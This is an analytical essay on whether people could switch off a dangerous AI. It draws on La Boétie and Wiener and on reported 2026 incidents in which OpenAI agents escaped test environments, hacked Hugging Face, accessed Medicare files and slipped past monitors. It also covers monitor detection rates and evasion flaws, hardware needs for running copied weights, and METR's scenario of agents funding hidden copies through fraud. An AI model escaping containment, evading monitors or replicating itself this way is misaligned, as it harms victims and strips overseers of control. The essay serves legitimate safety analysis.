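Kings depended on their subjects, and any of a king's guards could have killed him, yet many kings ruled until they died of old age. An AI that depended on people might likewise be powerful, although sceptics often treat such dependence as evidence that it would be weak.

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, printed posthumously in 1576, the French judge Étienne de La Boétie asked why people obey a government at all. He pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own and gets the rest from the people he oppresses. In La Boétie's view, they don't need to attack him, because he will fall if they stop supporting him.

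La Boétie gave several reasons why people keep supporting a tyrant, including habit. The first generation submits because it is forced to, but he thought that later generations, who have known nothing else, obey willingly and regard their condition as natural. He placed even more weight on private advantage, which he wrote protects a tyrant more than guards and weapons do, and he called this "the mainspring and the secret of domination". A handful of people profit from being close to the tyrant, hundreds profit from being close to them, and thousands more profit further down, until a large part of the country has something to lose if he falls.

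La Boétie was writing about human rulers, so extending his argument to AI goes beyond what he claimed. But his explanation requires only that people who could bring a ruler down together each have reasons not to act alone, and users of an AI could easily be in that situation. The ruler doesn't need to be strong, clever or even particularly active.

Suppose a hundred firms compete with each other, and the same AI cuts each firm's costs by a tenth. If only one firm gives up the AI, its costs will be about 11% higher than its rivals', and it may go out of business. If all hundred gave it up on the same day, none would be at a disadvantage to the others. Every manager might think the industry would be safer without the AI and still keep using it. Giving it up would also get harder over time, as firms became used to it and hired people who had never done the work any other way.

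Amadori and colleagues report that many experts expect the pressure to let AI make decisions to be strongest in competitive fields such as war. A general who makes every decision himself may lose to one who lets an AI decide faster. Either side might therefore hand decisions to an AI it doesn't much trust if it fears the other side's AI more.

An AI differs from a tyrant in some ways that favour the sceptics. A government can usually order competing firms to stop using an AI on the same day, whereas nobody above a tyrant can order his subjects to stop obeying him. A firm that gives up an AI loses only the service, while a tyrant punishes people who desert him. And if an AI runs on one company's servers, that company can turn it off without anyone else's cooperation.

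An AI is also harder to remove than a tyrant. The company that could turn it off profits most from it, as a tyrant's closest courtiers profit most from his rule. No government can give orders to firms in every country, so one that bans an AI at home may put its own firms at a disadvantage abroad. Rulers' deaths regularly give their subjects a chance to change how they are governed, but an AI service can continue indefinitely, with each new model taking over the customers of the last.

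La Boétie's argument shows that a ruler can depend completely on his subjects and still rule them for a long time. La Boétie wrote the *Discourse* to persuade subjects that they could remove such a ruler, and his argument doesn't show that they can't.

### Impossible, too costly or too late

People who say that nobody could shut down a networked AI may mean that nobody has the physical means to stop every copy, that people have the means but won't accept the losses a shutdown would cause, or that by the time people act, the AI will already have done the damage or moved elsewhere. Most of the arguments support the second or third claim, and several would hold even if the AI were neither highly capable nor hostile.

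| Property | What it mainly makes a shutdown | Does it need a capable, ill-disposed AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Slower, and harder for outsiders | No |
| Dependence | Too costly | No |
| Rapid gains in power | Too late | Not to begin with, but probably to outpace every human response |
| Imperceptibility | Too late | Only if the AI hides on purpose |
| Defence | Too costly, or impossible if the defence succeeds | Not for lawyers and publicity, but probably for seizing weapons |
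| Replication | Too late, or impossible if copies are beyond anyone's reach | Not if people do the copying |

Physical impossibility is the hardest of the three to establish. Even if copies of an AI were scattered across the internet, people could in principle shut down every data centre and cut the power to every large computer. That would do more damage than people could accept, but it would still be possible. To make a shutdown impossible, the AI would have to protect its machines by force and keep them running without human help. None of the writers here shows how an AI would gain those abilities without assuming that it is already much more capable than the people opposing it.

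Yudkowsky and Soares make that assumption openly in the second half of their answer, and Druzin and colleagues make it whenever they write about superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues report that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible soon also think it would be impossible to control, unless someone first found a way to make it pursue its operators' goals. These experts think it would be so much better at strategy than people that it could outmanoeuvre any attempt to restrain it. Amadori and colleagues also describe a third group, who expect AI to take over many jobs without gaining abilities that overturn the existing order.

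The agreement among people who expect superintelligence that it couldn't be controlled is weaker evidence than it looks. If superintelligence means a system that can outmanoeuvre any human effort, then by definition people can't control it. The open questions are whether anyone will build such a system, and whether a system could be brilliant at planning and still fail for lack of money, machines and trust. Someone can take the prospect of superhuman AI seriously and still doubt that it would be powerful, as Lee does.

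The arguments about cost don't have this problem, because people already depend on systems that nobody thinks are intelligent. Their weakness is that people who can easily switch to a rival model don't depend much on the one they have, as Emerson's theory implies. Dependence protects a particular model only if no good substitute exists, switching takes a long time, or the substitutes have the same fault.

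Whether a shutdown is too costly also depends on how dangerous people think the AI is. Suppose a shutdown would cost a country £10 billion, and a dangerous AI would do £100 billion of damage. A government that compared only expected losses would switch the AI off if it put the chance of danger above 10%. If the AI's aims were hard to detect and officials put the chance at only 2%, they would leave it on. But if the country had kept backup systems and trained staff, so that a shutdown cost only £1 billion, the threshold would fall to 1% and the same 2% estimate would lead them to switch it off.

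## Whether people would notice and switch it off in time

The off-switch argument assumes that people would notice the danger in time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener questioned this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). If people build a machine that handles incoming data faster than they can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), he recalled often hearing that learning machines pose no new danger because people can turn them off. He replied that to do this effectively, people need to know "whether the danger point has come", and that having made the machine doesn't guarantee they will know this.

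Wiener compared the operator of such a machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles may be sound, but he can't stand up because he gets no sense from them of his body's position. Similarly, a working off switch doesn't help an operator who has no information about when to use it.

Wiener's evidence was a checkers program that learned from its own games. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat its programmer, and Wiener concluded that the programmer no longer had completely effective control of it. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the programmer could still see the board and turn off the computer. Wiener's argument is more convincing when people can't watch what a machine is doing, or would take too long to understand it.

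Besides the machine's speed, delay can also come from people noticing a problem late or not knowing how to stop it. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory that runs at full output until its owner goes bankrupt, because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. He knows he is in trouble, but if he had to look up the right spell in his master's books, he might drown before he found it.

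To stop a dangerous AI, people have to notice that something is wrong, trace the problem to a particular system, decide to stop that system, and then do so. Each step takes time, during which the AI keeps running.

### How long OpenAI took to notice

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. An agent is an AI program that carries out long tasks with little or no supervision. The Reuters article *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai) reports that an agent first tried to leave its isolated test environment around 9 July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face called the FBI, and on 16 July it announced that "an autonomous AI agent system" had hacked it.

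OpenAI realised that the agent was its own only after that announcement, according to two of Reuters' sources. Its staff found clues in their logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first spoke about the attack on or around 20 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but didn't say what they were.

OpenAI also found out late, and partly by luck, according to its own account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), gives a chronology based on a talk the company gave at a security conference in August. According to the chronology, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to take a security precaution and discovered that Hugging Face had already taken it in response to the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

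According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour behind the attack to more than two months before the break-in. In Willison's chronology, an agent first tried to get round its restrictions on 8 May, 64 days before the attack began. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded one of OpenAI's internal systems and caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the damage and fixed the weakness that the agents had used, but a week later the agents were inside Hugging Face. The engineers had seen an effect of the agents' behaviour, but they apparently treated it as a fault to fix and did not recognise how much further the agents might go.

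There were other warnings. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI's models had already behaved strangely, and one said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters couldn't establish whether any of this was connected to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Part of the difficulty was the amount of activity. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several tests at once, and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data they produce. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days. Earlier accounts had mentioned only one or two agents. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message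 board. A person reading one every minute for eight hours a day would need about 146 days to read them all. This closely resembles the situation Wiener described.

Another case took much longer to discover. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The ranges below allow for any date in August.

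| Delay | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| From the first unauthorised access to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| From discovery to telling the victim | None, because OpenAI found out through the victim | 10 to 40 days |
| Total | 9 days | 84 days |

Hugging Face noticed an intruder and investigated, and its announcement may have helped OpenAI make the connection. The Australian government didn't hear about the Medicare files until OpenAI told it. These two cases suggest, though they can't establish, that an AI that causes obvious trouble will attract attention within days, while one that quietly reads files can go unnoticed for months. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity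 by its agents. Many of those organisations presumably hadn't known about it.

These cases weaken the premise that people would notice in time, but they don't show that an unnoticed AI becomes powerful. The agents had about two months, and the Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that they got into a cluster of OpenAI's computers and obtained secret keys, and that some of the company's internal data became exposed to the public internet. That is a serious security failure, but it is far from control of anything a country depends on. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole sequence. A delay of nine days, or 84, would be fatal only if the AI could do something irreversible in that time.

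Outsiders also know less about the incident than the length of the reports suggests. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack, and let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, into its offices for only a few days. OpenAI's own report covers the whole two months but in less depth. The reports therefore describe the attack in more detail than the period before it, when somebody could have prevented it.

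### What the companies' kill switches do

Since the attack, AI companies have been working on ways to notice and stop an agent sooner. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) describes several of these "kill switches". Most combine monitoring software, rules for staff, and controls on what an agent may use, and none is a physical button.

OpenAI uses an AI system to monitor the reasoning that its agents write out as they work. When this monitor detects something that looks dangerous, it alerts the staff on duty, who must pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says it eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It also says the present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

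If that is right, the new arrangement would have stopped the agents before the attack. In fact, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to learn that the agents were responsible. But a company that designs an alarm after a break-in will naturally design it to catch that break-in, and the next incident may look different.

The 30-minute rule may prove more important than the monitor. In most organisations, someone who wants to stop a running system has to persuade a manager that it is dangerous. Under OpenAI's rule, someone who wants to keep it running has to show that it is safe, and the agent stops if nobody can tell. This partly answers Wiener, because staff can stop the agent when they are merely unsure whether the danger point has come. The rule is practical because pausing a research agent for an afternoon does little harm. A hospital's AI would need a different rule, or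 a very good backup to take over during a pause.

All of this depends on the monitor raising an alert. Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each one past the monitor 10 times. Axios reported that the monitor caught 50% of malicious behaviour. But half of the attacks escaped detection in all 10 trials, and the monitor caught only eight every time. It must have caught the other 12 in some trials but not others, so the 50% apparently counts every attack caught at least once. A real attack may give the monitor only one chance, and the average detection rate in a single trial must have been between 23% and 47%.

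Attackers may also have more than one method available. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has patched only some of them. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported similar problems at OpenAI, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

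An AI monitor may also be too ready to believe the AI it is watching. To help analyse the Hugging Face incident, METR used AI models similar to those that had taken part in it. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told the Indian Express that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the analysis, which he called "very credulous". People can't read 70,000 messages in time, so the practical answer is probably to use several different AI monitors and have people check a sample of their judgements, though this would make the monitoring slower and more expensive.

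The other switches in the Axios article work by taking away what an agent needs. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. It lets an operator halt one request, one agent or, in an emergency, everything on a company's account, and then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. This is a faster and more precise way to end a process or close an account, two of the six off switches described earlier. It is probably most useful against agents a company knows it has.

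The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a more drastic off switch in 2024. AI chips would run only with a valid operating licence, so anyone able to withhold the licence could stop them. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to AI chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all the most advanced ones. Chips already in use without it would presumably keep working.

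### The pauses of 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that AI companies would act on warnings if doing so cost them revenue. In the second half of 2026, two of the leading companies stopped some of their work because of warnings.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, on models the company was preparing for release. According to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*, the company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

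Anthropic found that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause was broader, covering the company's internal use of its most capable models as well as their training. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments, and that some reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws the agents had found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its shutdown systems. It said the tests hadn't found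 an easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. Training resumed on 1 October.

Later in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions.

These decisions refute the strongest version of the claim, that a company will never stop an AI it hopes to make money from. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example, because OpenAI decided not to sell it when it was nearly ready. Satter and colleagues reported in July that the company's executives were preparing for a possible sale of shares to the public, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

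But none of the four decisions withdrew a product that customers were already using. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up some future revenue and some time, though an 11-day pause is only about 3% of a year. The decisions didn't interrupt anyone's payroll or draw complaints from government ministers. So the pauses are good evidence that companies will delay their next model, but weak evidence that they would withdraw one already in use.

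Revenue also gives companies some reason to stop. A company whose agents have broken into another firm may lose customers, face lawsuits or prompt new laws, and a short pause may be the cheapest way to reassure people. On this view, companies stop once a danger has become public and embarrassing. That fits what happened at OpenAI, which announced its first pause about four weeks after disclosing the attack. It is less clear that OpenAI would have paused over a danger known only to its own engineers. The best evidence that it might is that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over trouble found in internal tests, but by then it was already under close scrutiny.

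Yudkowsky and Soares could also say that they were partly right. They expected companies to dismiss escape attempts until one succeeded, and OpenAI's pauses came after a successful one. A sceptic can reply that this attempt did limited damage and led to real changes, and that people usually learn to handle dangerous technology this way. That reply holds only if people can survive and recognise the first serious incident, as they did here.

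OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to start training again. The outside researchers hadn't verified its fixes, and their list of vulnerabilities came out three weeks after training resumed.

### A crisis with an unknown attacker

The Hugging Face attack ended before anyone had worked out whose agents were responsible. In a larger attack, people would have to decide what to stop while it was still going on. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players had to make that decision. RAND, an American research organisation, ran it four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with different players each time.

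Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security. Each game lasted two hours and had two turns.

In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on software-controlled machines, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and similar attacks were reported around the world. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players received confirmation that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which were spreading through computer systems worldwide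 and had begun to take over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and their motives were unknown.

In the first turn, the players' advice depended mainly on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further, which it could not reasonably do while preparing to fight China.

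Blaming the wrong party could therefore be worse than a delay. A government that blamed China for a rogue AI's actions would antagonise the country whose help it most needed, and the agents would gain time without having to deceive anyone. In the game, the players were told who was responsible after a week. After the real Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI, with full access to its logs, took about a week to identify its own agents. A government investigating somebody else's agents might take longer.

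The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and making plans to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could take these steps on the first day. But isolating a data centre disrupts everyone who uses it, and a government that doesn't know what it is looking for may isolate the wrong one.

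In all four games, players doubted whether the United States could shut down the affected machines on a wide scale. They wanted a list of the infrastructure to unplug first, but they had none and didn't know which machines were most at risk. Private companies make and run most such machines, some of them abroad, so officials would need the companies' cooperation at short notice. Some players thought the off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, in case the attackers had compromised the software. In the second turn, players' ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

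The players said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. So officials in a real crisis might be quite willing to switch systems off. They might also switch off far more than they needed to, because they couldn't tell which systems were dangerous.

The exercise provides little evidence about whether an AI could spread so far, because the designers wrote that into the scenario. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI, but they were judging a situation in which the agents had already reached systems all over the world. The exercise is more useful for showing that experienced officials lacked a plan, a list and a quick way to identify the attacker, all of which a government could have before any such AI existed.

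### Stopping a system that people rely on

Even if officials know which system to stop, stopping it may hurt the people they are trying to protect. Conscious Entities' *the kill switch* (2016) gives the example of a computer that runs air traffic control. Whoever unplugs it then has to land all the planes with pencil and paper. The post gives the usual remedy of keeping backup systems, simpler substitutes that are good enough for a while, and tools that people can take away from the central AI and work by hand.

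Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* explains why people would still hesitate to do so. The losses from a shutdown fall on particular people, such as shareholders, employees and customers, who will complain. The benefit, avoiding an unknown chance of an unknown disaster, is spread across everyone on Earth. A successful shutdown also leaves no proof that it was necessary. In 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in unusually cold weather despite warnings, and everyone aboard died. If NASA had postponed the launch, no explosion would have shown that the warnings were right, and critics could have called the delay excessive.

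The essay's main example is OpenAI. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but soon took him back under pressure from investors and from employees, who had a large sum at stake in a planned sale of shares. The essay treats this as a rehearsal for how people might shut down an AI and then be forced to turn it back on. A reader replied that the board had support at first, but lost it when it became clear that the board had no good reason to give for the dismissal. On this reading, people will accept a shutdown if somebody can explain why it is necessary.

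The events of 2026 give some support to the view that people would switch off a dangerous AI in time, since OpenAI's reason for pausing was easy to explain and the pauses held. But the evidence that an AI is dangerous may often be more like the board's evidence against Altman, a pattern of small signs that worries the people closest to it without persuading anyone else.

A shutdown can also go wrong in ordinary ways. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay and turned it off 16 hours later because it had started to produce offensive messages. A week later the company accidentally turned it back on during a test. The essay points out that in 2023, anyone who wanted to stop GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would have had to stop several services at OpenAI and others at Microsoft, which ran its own copies. Some experimental copies might not have been recorded anywhere.

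Cloud outages give a rough idea of what a sudden shutdown would do. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest provider of rented computing, disrupted more than a thousand companies. Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and the website of Britain's tax authority all had trouble. According to Amazon, the fault began in its data centres in northern Virginia, when two automated programs that updated an address record interfered with each other and left the record blank. Other software then couldn't find one of Amazon's main databases. Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but the failure had spread to other services, and the whole system took about 15 hours to return to normal.

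A fault at Amazon's Virginia site cut off services for British customers. Some of Amazon's worldwide services relied on that site, so even a company whose own programs ran elsewhere could depend on it. A fallback is much less useful if it shares a part with the system it replaces, and often nobody finds the shared part until it fails. The outage also lasted several times longer than the original fault, which suggests that restarting a large AI system after switching it off would be slow and untidy.

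The same outage partly supports the sceptics. A large part of the internet worked badly for most of a day, without warning, and people put up with it. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous AI for a day could probably do so with tolerable disruption, and could warn hospitals and banks first. A longer shutdown would be harder. Most of Amazon's customers waited because they expected the service to return within hours, but a company whose AI may be off for months needs another way to do the work.

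Sourbut counts other people's dependence on a system among the properties that make it hard to unplug. The usual reply is that fallbacks reduce this dependence, but they do so only if they work. Suppose that stopping an AI would cost a country £1 billion a day without a working fallback and £100 million a day with one. If nobody has tested the fallback and it has an even chance of working, the expected cost is £550 million a day. If regular tests of the same equipment have raised that chance to 95%, the expected cost falls to £145 million a day.

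Second Thoughts recommends rehearsing shutdowns, agreeing in advance on when to order one, and giving the decision to an independent body, much as a range safety officer decides when to destroy a rocket that has gone off course. It also recommends keeping advanced AI out of critical systems and not letting too much of the economy depend on one design. Even with these measures, it considers shutdown an "extremely questionable safety plan", because a rogue AI might act too quickly or disguise what it was doing. Fallbacks don't remove this doubt about whether people would notice the danger, but they can make a shutdown less disruptive, so that people need less evidence to justify one.

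Fallbacks are hard to maintain because they cost money every day and are rarely useful. A company that keeps trained clerks in reserve has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, and will be tempted to let them go after a few years without needing them. Rehearsals are cheaper than a permanent reserve. A hospital that worked without its AI for one day every three months would give up the system for about 1% of the year. Its staff would stay in practice, and its managers would find out which jobs nobody remembered how to do.

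## Where else a copied AI system could run

A shutdown ends an AI system only if no working copy runs elsewhere. When OpenAI paused its most capable models in September 2026, it was presumably the only organisation that held their weights, so no one else could keep running them. A developer that has published its weights can delete its own copy and close its own service, but everyone who has downloaded the file can keep using it. Thieves can also copy weights that a company meant to keep secret.

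Most people who download an AI model want it to write code or summarise documents, and they would stop it if they had a good reason to. Copies weaken the off-switch argument if their owners refuse to stop them or if they run on a computer without its owner's knowledge. How many such copies there could be depends on what hardware a copy needs, who has that hardware, and how easily anyone could find the machines in use.

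### The memory one copy needs

The French company Mistral published the weights of its largest model, Large 4, on 29 October 2026, and lists it as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, people may modify the model and use it commercially, but need a separate licence to offer it to others as a service. Companies with legal departments have reason to follow these terms, but criminals can ignore them, and Mistral can't take back copies that people have downloaded.

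Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 1,050 gigabytes, all of which must fit in the chips' memory for the model to answer at a useful speed. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have 1,128 gigabytes, barely enough to hold the model. Engineers can also store the parameters less precisely, at half a byte each, which should shrink the weights to 525 gigabytes. Four H200s could hold that, as could 17 top gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each.

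The half-byte file that people can download is larger than half a byte per parameter would imply. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) gives its size as about 610 gigabytes. NVIDIA explains that such files keep some parts of a model at higher precision because rounding them would damage the model too much. Its own Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, takes up 352 gigabytes in this format instead of 275.

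| Version of Large 4 | Size of the weights | 141-gigabyte chips needed | 32-gigabyte cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per parameter | 1,050 GB | 8 | 33 |
| Half a byte, in theory | 525 GB | 4 | 17 |
| Half-byte file as published | 610 GB | 5 | 20 |
| A more compressed version by outside developers | 298 GB | 3 | 10 |

For the half-byte file, Mistral recommends four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips, which have more memory than the H200. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Unsloth, a start-up, has compressed the model further, to 233 gigabytes, but that nobody has publicly measured how much ability the model lost. A heavily compressed copy may therefore be noticeably worse than the model Mistral tested.

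These figures are for a fairly large open model. The leading closed models may be several times larger, though developers don't publish their sizes. If one of them filled 5 terabytes, a thief would need 36 H200s to run it instead of eight, which would be harder to get.

### What the memory figures leave out

A model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and longer text needs more. Large 4 can in principle handle a million tokens at once, with each token averaging about three quarters of an English word. Running the one-byte version on eight H200s leaves only 78 gigabytes for this, so the practical limit may be much lower. The shortage would affect an AI that has to remember weeks of its own work more than one that answers short questions.

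Large 4 saves a lot of arithmetic by using only about 52 billion parameters, or 5% of its total, for each token. It contains 128 specialised sub-networks and uses four of them per token, plus one that is always active. This doesn't save much memory, because the next token may need a different four.

Staff at Hugging Face ran Large 4 on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. They must have used one of the compressed versions, since the 610-gigabyte file wouldn't have fit in memory. Fifteen tokens a second is faster than most people read, so it would be fast enough for a chatbot with one user. An agent on a long task might write a million tokens, which would take about 18 and a half hours.

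Spreading a model over many ordinary computers makes it slower still. Suppose 17 people in different houses each have one gaming card, and each card holds a seventeenth of the model. Every token has to pass through all 17 cards in turn. If each transfer over the internet takes 0.05 seconds, one token takes 0.85 seconds, even if the cards do their arithmetic instantly. The group could get a fair amount done in total by working on many tasks at once, but each task would be very slow. Data centres avoid this by putting the chips next to each other and connecting them with very fast links.

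A large model can run outside a large data centre, but it needs more memory than a typical gaming computer has. According to Spider's Web, such a computer has 16 to 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a graphics card with less than 20 gigabytes. The likely hosts for a full copy of Large 4 are therefore companies, universities, small cloud providers and a few wealthy hobbyists.

### Who owns the chips

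Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. One H100-equivalent is the amount of arithmetic that one Nvidia H100 chip can do. The 29% outside the five companies therefore comes to about 4.4 million H100-equivalents.

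An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so eight H100-equivalents is a reasonable estimate of what one full copy of Large 4 needs. At that rate, the hardware outside the five largest operators could run more than half a million copies. This is a very generous upper limit, because many of the chips have too little memory or sit in unsuitable machines, and nearly all of them are already in use. Some also belong to large firms such as xAI, which guard their data centres as closely as Amazon does. But even 1% of this hardware could run over 5,000 copies.

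The rest of the world is gaining chips even as the five companies' share grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so everyone else's holdings must have more than doubled that year, despite their smaller share.

Anyone searching these machines would first need to know where they were. Epoch AI works from financial reports and analysts' estimates, which don't capture every owner, and it has no comprehensive breakdown of how capacity is distributed among the smaller ones. A government could find out more by demanding sales records from Nvidia and its distributors, but it would have to do this before an emergency for the records to be much use.

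A chip's owner also doesn't always decide what it runs. The large cloud companies rent much of their capacity to customers, and Microsoft already offers Large 4 through its cloud. A copy of an AI could therefore run on a rented Microsoft server, under the name of a customer nobody has reason to suspect. Microsoft could close the account within minutes if it knew which one to close. If the copy ran on a server in an engineering firm's basement, the firm might notice it easily, but the authorities might not know it was there.

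### How good the freely available models are

Copies of a weak model would matter much less than copies of the best one. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared open-weight and closed models on computer hacking and defence. It found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

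The comparison is relevant because an AI that spread by itself would depend heavily on these skills, but the gap may be wider in other kinds of work. Large 4 also isn't the strongest open-weight model. Lautier ranks it fifth on a general index of ability, and Mistral itself says several Chinese models are ahead of it.

If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, a company that keeps a dangerous model to itself delays the spread of similar abilities by about half a year. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 before shelving it, so an open-weight model with comparable hacking skills might appear between February and May 2027. That model's developer, not OpenAI, would decide whether to publish it, and developers may become more cautious as their models become more dangerous.

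### Stopping an AI that has left the data centre

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out what governments would need to stop dangerous AI. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Most of the paper concerns planned restrictions, but an appendix deals with emergencies, such as a rogue AI that is already running.

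They think shutting down an AI is technically fairly simple as long as it stays in data centres. Somebody has to find the machines it is using and switch them off. In the optimistic case, it has reached only a few data centres that are easy to locate. In the pessimistic case, many copies are running on people's own computers or on a botnet, a network of other people's computers that one operator covertly controls. Finding them all could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

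Their ideas for the pessimistic case show how few good options would be left. They suggest research into shutting down parts of the electricity grid, using electromagnetic pulse weapons, and launching cyberweapons on a huge scale, but say it is unclear whether any of this would work. Experienced officials in RAND's exercise also discussed electromagnetic pulses, which suggests that nobody has a much better idea.

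The paper grades each measure by how ready the technology is, and the grades again separate data centres from everything else. Tracking shipments of AI chips, inspecting data centres and restricting what they run all get the highest grade, meaning that they face no technical hurdle. Monitoring or restricting consumer computers gets the lowest, which is for measures without even a working prototype. Two ideas that would make a copied file less useful also get the lowest grade: models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes.

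It is much easier to act before an AI has spread. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, banks and online job platforms check that their customers are real people, and that governments urge the public not to help rogue AIs. Identity checks would cost little compared with an attack on the electricity grid. They would also catch some ordinary fraud, so companies would have a reason to adopt them even if they don't believe in rogue AI.

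### Whether an AI could pay its own way

An AI that nobody wants to host would have to pay for its hardware or steal it. In November 2024, METR, the institute that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. The paper describes a scenario in which AI agents obtain their own computers, make money, and use the money to run more copies. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale.

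METR assumed that the agents might capture 5% of the market in a common type of email fraud against businesses, which would earn them hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also estimated that gaming cards made up about 10% of the world's capacity for running AI models, so the agents could still buy hardware if sellers of data-centre chips refused to supply them. After talking to experts, METR concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their groups of computers from the police.

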